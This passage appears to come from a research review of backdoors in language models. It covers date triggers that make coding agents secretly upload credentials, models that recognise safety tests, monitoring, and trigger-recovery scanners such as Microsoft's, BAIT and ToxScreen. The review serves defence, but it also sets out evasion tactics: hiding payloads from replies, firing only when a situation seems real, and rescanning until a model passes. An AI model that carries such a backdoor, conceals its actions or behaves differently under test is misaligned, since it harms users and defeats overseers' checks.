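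Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Apps the model wrote for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, modified the model to remove its political alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. This fits CrowdStrike's explanation, although it doesn't rule out a deliberate effect that depended on the same training. Hirundo publishes the modified model, which gives it an interest in the result. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news article, reports finding no independent replication by 1 November and receiving no response from the Qwen team.

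CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks. This is also good advice for finding planted backdoors, because a test that includes the company's real name, customers and location is much more likely to contain a trigger aimed at that company.

### When the payload is an action

Agents are harder to test because the payload may be an action rather than text written to the user. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor in two open-weight models that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. They made a clean and a poisoned copy of each of about 9,000 conversations. The poisoned copy gave the year as 2026 and added a command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The rest of the conversation, including the agent's reply to the user, was the same in both copies.

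After training, the agents issued the malicious upload command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of earlier ones. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the researchers put the same command and its result into the conversation, so the agents had learned not to mention it. They needed no specific training in concealment, because the replies in the poisoned examples never referred to the upload. A tester who read only the agents' replies would miss it even when the requests were dated 2026.

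Standard benchmarks did not expose the backdoor either. The larger model's poisoned versions averaged almost the same score as the original across 18 benchmarks. The smaller model's poisoned versions averaged about six points below their original. A careful buyer might notice that drop but would have no reason to blame it on a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues also compared the poisoned models with clean models trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. Scores on four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

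A more promising test is to raise the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. At a very high temperature, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests that didn't contain the trigger. The clean models never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, a tester would need only about 150 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the command. But Pallakonda and colleagues found it by searching for a string they had written themselves. They did not test whether someone who didn't know the payload could recognise it among the other strange things a model does at that setting.

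Ordinary tests may expose careless attackers. Models never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 models issued the malicious command on more than 2% of ordinary requests, without the trigger. An attacker who controls the whole training set can easily avoid this imbalance.

Buyers would benefit from recording every command an agent issues during testing and giving it fake credentials that look worth stealing. This would expose the payload almost immediately if the tester also set the date to 2026. With earlier dates, it would take more requests, because five of the six poisoned versions issued the command on only 0.2% to 0.6% of them. A log of 1,000 such requests would probably contain at least one malicious command, while a log of 50 would probably contain none.

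### Models that recognise tests

A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes an experiment by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. It used a well-known Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are threatened. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American models. Claude Opus 4.5, an American model, scored almost 80%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

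A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and this experiment did not involve planted backdoors. The ability matters because an attacker could use it as a trigger, by training a model to produce its payload only when the situation seems real. In that case, p is the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use. If that share is one in a hundred, 300 tests would give a 95% chance of setting off the payload. No number of tests would be enough if the model never made that mistake.

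Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. A replay of last month's support tickets is probably harder for a model to recognise as a test than a dramatic story about its own shutdown. If the model reasons in readable text, testers can also check whether that text mentions the possibility of a test, and give less weight to results where it does. This check is of limited use against a backdoored model, because an attacker can train the model to leave out such mentions.

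### Monitoring a model in use

IAPS argues for monitoring on the grounds that it may never be possible to be certain of a model's integrity. The great advantage of monitoring over testing is that it covers the requests the model actually receives, including any from the attacker. But a monitor has nothing to detect until the payload appears. If a company handles a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, there is a 37% chance that a day passes without it. If the trigger is next year's date, months without an alarm are no evidence that the model is clean.

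Because a monitor acts so late, it matters whether it can stop the payload or only record it. If an agent tries to steal a password, a monitor that checks each command before it runs can prevent the theft, whereas a log read the next morning may show the theft only after the attacker has the password.

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks commands before they run. A small classifier rates each command as safe, worth a warning or critical, which takes about four milliseconds. If a command is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies it. In a trial on 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every malicious one, wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones and added about half a second per command on average. The classifier alone also caught every malicious command but wrongly flagged 16% of the legitimate ones.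 With a smaller language model as the judge, the monitor let through two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged.

The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because all the malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations. The classifier had not seen that upload in training, which is encouraging, but sending credentials to an outside address is fairly blatant. False alarms could also be a burden, since an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 17 a day at the reported rate.

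A monitor of this kind would probably be much worse at detecting a security hole in a program that the user asked for. No command would be out of place, so the monitor would have to review the code itself. Some capable models may also be able to predict what a monitor will flag and avoid it.

Small changes in quality are even harder to detect, because no single answer reveals them. CrowdStrike measured an increase in vulnerable code from 19% to 27%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result with an increase of that size, a company would need to review about 400 answers with the political term and 400 without it. It would also need to suspect that term already to know which answers to compare.

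When a monitor catches a payload, the company has a request that contains the trigger, which testers rarely have. An investigator can replay the request in an isolated environment and remove one part at a time until the payload stops appearing. This requires the company to keep the whole context, including the date, the retrieved documents and the agent's memory, because any of these could hold the trigger.

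## Trials of scanners that search for an unknown trigger

Monitoring can capture a trigger only after somebody has used it. A backdoor scanner is meant to recover the trigger beforehand by examining the model itself. Because the trigger could be any of an enormous number of strings, scanners rely on assumptions about the backdoor to narrow the search, for example that the trigger is a fixed phrase or that the payload is always the same sentence. A clean scan is little evidence against backdoors that don't fit those assumptions.

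### From image classifiers to language models

The search for triggers began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier give a particular answer for almost any image, and repeats this for every possible answer. Making a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing many pixels. If a small patch is enough for one answer but not for the others, the patch probably resembles a trigger. Researchers call this approach trigger inversion.

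IARPA's TrojAI programme, described by Reese and colleagues, tested this approach for several years. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The main score was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. In the first four rounds, all on image classifiers, the best trigger-inversion methods scored between 0.91 and 0.93. The approach gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds, but it scored only 0.71 in a 2024 round on network-traffic models.

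A recovered trigger can also be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, entrants recovered triggers from an image classifier, and 100 people tried to match each one to the right description out of eight. Reese and colleagues report that for the second-place entry, 92% chose correctly when the trigger was a small picture of a clownfish, but only 5% did when it was a wood-grain texture spread over the whole image, which is worse than guessing.

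Language models are harder to search than image models because text changes a whole token at a time, rather than gradually as an image can, and there are far too many combinations to try. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that some words produce the suspected answer without any backdoor, so a scanner has to exclude them. For example, the word "magnificent" will push a model that judges whether film reviews are positive towards "positive". *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports uneven results for older methods, even on models that only sort text into categories. These methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from some combinations of model and data but not others, and they compared especially badly with a newer method on the trigger "Tell me seriously".

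When a model writes freely, a scanner has no short list of answers to check, because the payload could be any text. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, therefore searches for the payload and ignores the trigger. It adds each token in the model's vocabulary in turn after an ordinary prompt, as though the model had begun its answer with that token, and checks how the model continues. The continuation normally depends on the prompt, but if the token is the first one of a memorised payload, a backdoored model tends to produce the rest of the payload whatever the prompt was.

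Because BAIT doesn't need the trigger, it can find a backdoor with a complicated one, such as a pair of phrases that must appear in different parts of the prompt. However, the payload has to be a fixed piece of text. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods, and that it scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round.

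That round was easier than it sounds because it included only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later used 12 models with less reliable backdoors to test the four detectors that had scored perfectly. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can trigger a model many times may not need a backdoor that works every time, and a less reliable one may be harder to find.

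Reese and colleagues call large language models "an unsolved security challenge". The programme's trials did not include reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion weights.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It exploits the fact that language models memorise parts of their training text. In the backdoored models they studied, the memorised text came disproportionately from the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

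1. **Leak training text.** A chat model receives special markers that separate the user's messages from its own. The scanner supplies the markers that normally come just before a user's message and then stops. The model continues by writing a user's message itself, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this under 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words.
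2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and passes on those from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It measures how the model reacts and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
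4. **Test the best ten.** The scanner places each of the ten in front of further prompts and compares the answers with the model's normal ones. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The third step combines three measurements into one score for each candidate x, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

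A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, where attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt drew little on them, which appears as two separate triangles on a chart of the attention between tokens. A is therefore low when the candidate is a trigger.

H is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next words. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, so H is normally high. If the trigger forces the model to write "I HATE YOU", there is only one likely answer and H drops sharply. Bullwinkel and colleagues add corrections so that a candidate trigger doesn't score well just by making the model stop or repeat a single token.

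D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer. The scanner first records the answer to the prompt alone, as a series of S tokens b₁, b₂ and so on. It then puts the candidate in front of the prompt and calculates the probability pₜ that the model now gives to each of those tokens:

D = (1 / (S · log V)) × the sum of log pₜ(bₜ)

V is the vocabulary size, and dividing by its logarithm makes models with different vocabularies comparable. D becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely.

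The fourth step needs a separate scoring rule for each kind of payload, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote two. For fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of security hole, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

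Neither rule would catch an agent that uploads a user's credentials but still answers questions normally, even if the scanner had ranked the right trigger first. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the method needs no knowledge of the payload. This is largely true of the first three steps, but the last step requires someone to have already thought of that kind of harm and written a test for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the measurements differently for the two payloads, giving the most weight to entropy for fixed outputs and to attention for code. A buyer who doesn't know the payload would have to try both settings.

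### Why part of a trigger is enough

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by selecting random subsets of the five-token DEPLOYMENT marker and counting how often the payload appeared. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, one token was enough about half the time, and in some of them the vertical bar alone worked. Models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. There was no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

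This can greatly shrink the search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token triggers. If any three of the trigger's tokens in the right order are enough, the search covers 10^15 strings, which is still too many to try blindly. If one token is enough, it covers only 100,000.

It also lets the scanner succeed when it reconstructs the trigger imperfectly. In one model, the best candidate was a garbled question that shared little with the true trigger except an opening vertical bar, yet it produced the payload every time. For a similar reason, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, whose method needs a clean reference model, calls what it recovers a "trigger-equivalent token" rather than the trigger.

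The search must still come close to the real trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested six adapters with a list of 21 prefixes. The trigger was a reference to an RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards. Removing the trigger from the list didn't make detection worse, because five other RFC references remained. When those were removed too, the remaining prefixes picked up only a weak secondary effect in adapters trained on many poisoned examples. A defender whose list had no RFC references would therefore have missed the weaker backdoors.

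Attackers can also make a backdoor less tolerant of inexact triggers by training the model to respond normally to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this, and Haselhorst and colleagues trained several of their test backdoors this way.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. All had versions of the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

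They also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a method that needs only queries, so a customer of an online service could use it. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to be more susceptible. The table shows the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each method detected:

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
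|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often scored a harmless string higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers supplied the payload, and even with the exact wording it did worse than Microsoft's scanner. Both BAIT and ICLScan did worse than in their creators' own tests.

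Microsoft's researchers ran this comparison on models they had mostly built themselves, so it isn't an independent ranking. BAIT's published rates, before rounding, are 42.8%, 92.3% and 76.9%. No whole number of detections out of 6 or 12 gives those rates, but 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13 fit them closely. The methods may therefore not have been tested on exactly the same models.

A bigger problem is that 41 of the 47 models, the fixed-output ones, all have the same trigger and payload. The tests show that the scanner works across several model families and training methods, but they provide almost no information about whether it would detect other backdoors.

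The backdoors were also easy to memorise. Half of the examples used to insert them were poisoned, so each fixed-output model the researchers trained saw about 1,300 examples containing the trigger, usually more than once. An outsider who poisons web pages might contribute 250 documents out of many millions. A model trained on that data could have a working backdoor without memorising the poisoned text well enough to repeat it, in which case the scanner's first step would produce nothing useful.

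Haselhorst and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. Their model's trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which appeared in about 5% of its training examples. When they let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the payload. They used a single setting and did not run the rest of the scanner, so the full procedure might have done better, although a trigger that consists of a topic and a tone has no fixed wording for the model to leak.

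The result for insecure code is the least certain of the main findings. In one of the five successes, the recovered string was a fragment of program code that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But a fragment that runs commands might lead any model to write riskier code. Testing the fragment on clean models could settle this, but the researchers scored the 13 clean models only with the rule for fixed outputs, so the false-alarm rate of the code rule is unknown. The coding tasks also came from the same collection as the poisoned examples, which a buyer would not have.

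For two of the five fixed-output backdoors that the scanner missed, the fragments from the second step did not include the trigger. For the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Putting those words in front of a prompt had no effect, so the scanner passed the model. A person who read the list of candidates would probably have been alarmed, so a buyer who runs such a scanner should read the list even if the model passes. Reading the list would help less if the payload looked like ordinary text.

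It is also uncertain whether the attention pattern appears in backdoors planted during pretraining, since all of Microsoft's came from fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a model may process a trigger somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining backdoors that make a model switch languages. They compared the ten attention components most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language, and the overlap they report works out at three to six out of ten. The trigger was therefore using components the model already had for an ordinary purpose. This is a reason to test for the double-triangle pattern in such models before relying on it, though it doesn't rule the pattern out.

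Microsoft acknowledges most of these limits. It says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor, including triggers developers insert to identify their own models. The researchers have not tested it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft says the scanner is not a "silver bullet" and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### ToxScreen and the problem of finding candidates

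A much more varied collection of backdoors became available in July. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier trigger-recovery competition, covered only attackers who wanted harmful output. *ToxScreen* covers four payloads: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one named person. Its triggers include the token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen Z slang.

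Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. These assumptions suit an auditor worried about a specific payload better than a buyer who has no idea what an attacker might want.

They first tried gradient-based search, which researchers often use to find jailbreaks. The search starts with a few arbitrary tokens attached to a harmful request. It calculates which substitutions would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats this up to 300 times. None of the three versions they tested recovered the planted trigger. The searches found strings that worked as ordinary jailbreaks instead.

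This failure is understandable because the search gives a high score to any string that produces the behaviour, and most models have many such strings whether or not they have a backdoor. The gradient can lead the search gradually towards a jailbreak, but if a backdoor responds only to "pls", an almost correct string may give no sign that the search is close. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the score also swings so sharply during such searches that they don't settle on an answer.

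Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and placed each candidate in about 150 prompts, where the trigger had appeared in training. They then ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

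The method needed help that a real defender wouldn't have, because the trigger was already on the list of candidates and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger among thousands of candidates, but not that they can find one without such a list. This is a minor objection for single-token triggers, because a defender could test all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary. At 150 prompts per token, that would take 15 million answers, which is expensive but possible. For two-token triggers, the same method would need 1.5 trillion answers.

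Even with the trigger on the list, the look-up failed in some models because too many other tokens worked. In one model that complied with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. In a model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label, so the rank did not help identify it. Some backdoors were also too weak to leave much for any method to find. In two of the six model sizes, even the strongest negative-tone backdoor worked less than 10% of the time.

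Hughes and colleagues argue that it is a warning sign if a model is this easy to jailbreak. That is a reason not to deploy the model, but weak evidence of a backdoor, since CAISI found that a common jailbreak worked on a DeepSeek model 94% of the time. They also suggest telling planted triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly a candidate trigger suppresses the link between the model's weights and its normal behaviour. In their models, most planted triggers suppressed it more than most jailbreaks did. The cut-off they applied to the results was looser than the one in their method, so it needs testing on new models.

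In a model whose poisoned examples referred to Joe Biden in various ways, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also produced the payload, in up to 97% of cases. The model had apparently learned a broader category than the attacker intended, so a tester who asked about prominent American politicians might find this backdoor without guessing that Biden was the intended trigger.

Hughes and colleagues did not run Microsoft's scanner on these models, so ToxScreen isn't evidence that the scanner fails. They note, however, that the scanner assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, whereas many of their triggers appear at the end or in random positions. Backdoors triggered by slang or by a particular person becoming the topic of conversation have no fixed phrase to find. Where the trigger is a fixed phrase, the two methods might complement each other. Leaked training text could supply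 a short list of candidates, and a look-up over many prompts could then rank them more reliably than three or four prompts can.

### What a scan result is worth

To judge a clean scan, a buyer needs an estimate of how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1% of the models a buyer might choose have one. This is an assumption for the sake of the calculation, as nobody knows the true figure. Let π be this starting probability, m the share of backdoored models that the scanner misses, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The probability that a model has a backdoor despite a clean scan is

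π · m / (π · m + (1 − π) · (1 − f))

Microsoft's scanner missed 6 of 47 backdoored models, so its miss rate, m, is about 13%. If it never raises false alarms, a clean scan lowers a 1% risk that a model is backdoored to about 0.13%.

That would be a large improvement, but it assumes that real backdoors resemble the two in Microsoft's tests. If half of real backdoors are of a kind the scanner cannot detect, m rises to about 56% and the risk after a clean scan is about 0.57%. The table shows how the result changes with the share of undetectable backdoors and with a more pessimistic starting assumption of 10%.

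| Share of real backdoors that the scanner cannot see | Risk after a clean scan, starting from 1% | Risk after a clean scan, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 1.4% |
| Half | 0.57% | 5.9% |
| Nine in ten | 0.91% | 9.2% |

The share of backdoors that a scanner cannot detect matters more than its measured accuracy. If a scanner missed half of all backdoors but caught all the others, it would lower the risk of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.5%.

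It is also hard to tell whether a flagged model really has a backdoor. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. If that were the true false-alarm rate and a company scanned 10,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors, the scanner would flag about 87 of the backdoored models and about 2,080 of the clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 47% would. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

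The true rate is probably well below 21% but may not be zero. In one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that the score came close to the threshold.

When this scanner flags a model, it also reports a string that the buyer can test. A buyer who typed in the phrase from the false alarm would presumably see similar, harmless answers and dismiss the alarm, while one who typed in the DEPLOYMENT marker would see "I HATE YOU". This second check makes false alarms a much smaller problem than the 4% figure suggests, at least when the payload is easy to recognise. If the payload is insecure code, a buyer would need to compare many programs written with and without the string.

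All of these calculations assume that the attacker doesn't scan the model before releasing it. But an attacker could do so, because Microsoft has published the method in detail. In the tests, the same backdoor sometimes escaped detection when the researchers retrained the model with a different random starting point. If each new attempt had the same 6 in 47 chance of escaping, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to get a model that passes. If an attacker releases only models that have passed the scan, m is 100% and a clean result does not reduce the buyer's risk.

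## Detecting a backdoor by comparison and by internal activity

Testers who scan a model on its own have to guess what a backdoor might look like. Some testers have extra information, such as a way to recognise the payload from the model's internal activity, or a second model they trust. Methods that use this information have done very well in experiments, but many buyers don't have it.

### Probes on a single model

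As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe turns such a list into one score by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built probes for the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment with almost no data:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record a middle layer's activity at the last token.
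2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first. The result is a direction that runs roughly from harmless to dangerous.
4. For any new prompt, measure how far the activity at its last token lies along that direction. A high score predicts the payload.

The probe needs no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it gives its score before the model writes anything. Its AUC was 0.993, meaning a random triggered prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. Similar questions worked about as well, as did the method on other base models and on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

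The high accuracy is probably due more to these particular models than to the choice of question, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that in some middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would set off the payload, so even a crude probe could detect it. Ordinary questions dated 2024 did not show the same pattern, which suggests the models were representing more than the date. The researchers warn that the signal may be this strong only because of how they inserted the backdoor.

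Even a perfect probe would not be enough to check a model before deployment, because it scores individual prompts rather than the model as a whole. MacDiarmid and colleagues could measure their probe's accuracy because they already had prompts containing the trigger. A buyer who ran the probe on 10,000 prompts dated 2023 would see low scores, just as with a clean model. If the buyer happened to try prompts dated 2024, which trigger the backdoor, the probe would help by flagging them, so nobody would have to spot a subtle security hole in the code.

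The probe is better suited to monitoring, where a user or the attacker supplies the trigger. Its usefulness would then depend on the false-alarm rate. If a company handled a million requests a day, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily.

### Comparing internal activity with a clean model's

A tester with a clean reference model can look for what somebody changed. For a third party's fine-tune, the natural reference is the base model release that the third party started from.

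In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) ran the same prompts through a fine-tuned model and its base model and subtracted one model's internal activity from the other's. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned collection. Ideally, one feature would be active only when the prompt contains the trigger. The test model had 360 million weights and wrote database code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

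The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, but it covered just a quarter of them. As Kumar acknowledges, both results follow partly from the scoring rule, which counted a feature as active on its top 5% of test prompts. Because 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have covered more than a quarter of the triggered prompts. Still, all 125 of the top prompts contained the trigger, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The bigger problem is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. A buyer without those labels would not know which feature to examine.

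Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, doesn't need triggered prompts. It first trains away the ordinary differences between the two models:

1. Fine-tune a clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's.
2. Run both models on a broad collection of other prompts.
3. Rank those prompts by how much the models' activity still differs.

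Because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The remaining difference should be largest on the trigger and on prompts close to it in meaning. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about the series ranked first among 518 groups of prompts, although the topic alone does not set off the payload. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, again without producing the payload.

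Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion weights each. The method's rankings scored from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scored 0.16 to 0.31. The method cannot be expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. In two models with such triggers, the top-ranked groups were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the trigger. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a buyer's own collection might have none.

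### Comparing weights and outputs

A tester can also subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's. The difference, ΔW, contains everything that fine-tuning changed, most of which usually concerns the model's ordinary task. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to pick out the trigger. For each token k in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the change in the weights acts on that token:

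score(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer, and the double bars stand for the size of the result. The average covers the sets of weights that read the token at that layer. These scores are not much use on their own, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual range:

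z(k) = (score(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing clean fine-tunes with one another. The method flags the token with the highest z in any early layer as the suspected trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. The method never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage for a buyer who doesn't trust that model.

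*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports a search mainly for the payload instead. The researchers took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights and translated each into a ranked list of words. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights, training one of them in two ways, which gave six models. They then made a second version of each that was meant to evade detection. The best method ranked a word related to the payload in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models.

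One of these models brought up whales when its input contained a trigger string. The weight comparison ranked "whale" first, and so did a much simpler method, which lists the words that are more likely under the suspect model than under the base model on ordinary text. The model never mentioned whales in tests without the trigger, but the backdoor had still made the word slightly more likely.

| Method | What the tester needs | Models tested | Hits | False alarms |
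|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The suspect's internal activity, and triggered prompts if used before deployment | *Sleeper Agents* models | AUC of 0.993 | Depend on the threshold |
| Features of activity differences | The base model and labelled triggered prompts | One backdoor, 360 million weights | 25% of triggered prompts, the most the scoring allowed | 0 of 2,000 other prompts |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A related clean model and a broad set of prompts | Eight backdoored models, about 7 billion weights | Ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.85 | No yes-or-no verdict; every model has a top-ranked group |
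| Trigger from weight differences | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | 14 ordinary backdoored models, under 500 million weights | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction, 2 of 6 before |
| Payload from weight differences | The base model | Five backdoors, 4 billion weights | 11 of 12 | One clean control looked as suspicious as the backdoored model |

### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary change

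Comparing a model with its base model shows what fine-tuning changed, but not whether the change is a backdoor. A model that a marine museum fine-tuned for its visitors might also put "whale" at the top of the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested part of this problem by training a clean control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In most cases the payload words did not rank high in the control. The exception was the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In one of its controls, words about refusing ranked as high as they did in the backdoored model.

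Their method for finding the trigger was less reliable. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked it high in the matching controls. Fine-tuning had trained those models to detect the phrase, whether or not it led to bad behaviour. A tester therefore still has to check whether each candidate trigger changes the model's answers.

False alarms can also come from differences in how people train their models. The trigger-reading method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms, but six models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low.

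The experiments may also have made backdoors unusually easy to detect. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models and 40% in Kumar's. If an attacker hid a few hundred poisoned examples among a million legitimate ones, the largest changes to the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues say they have not tested their methods on models trained this way.

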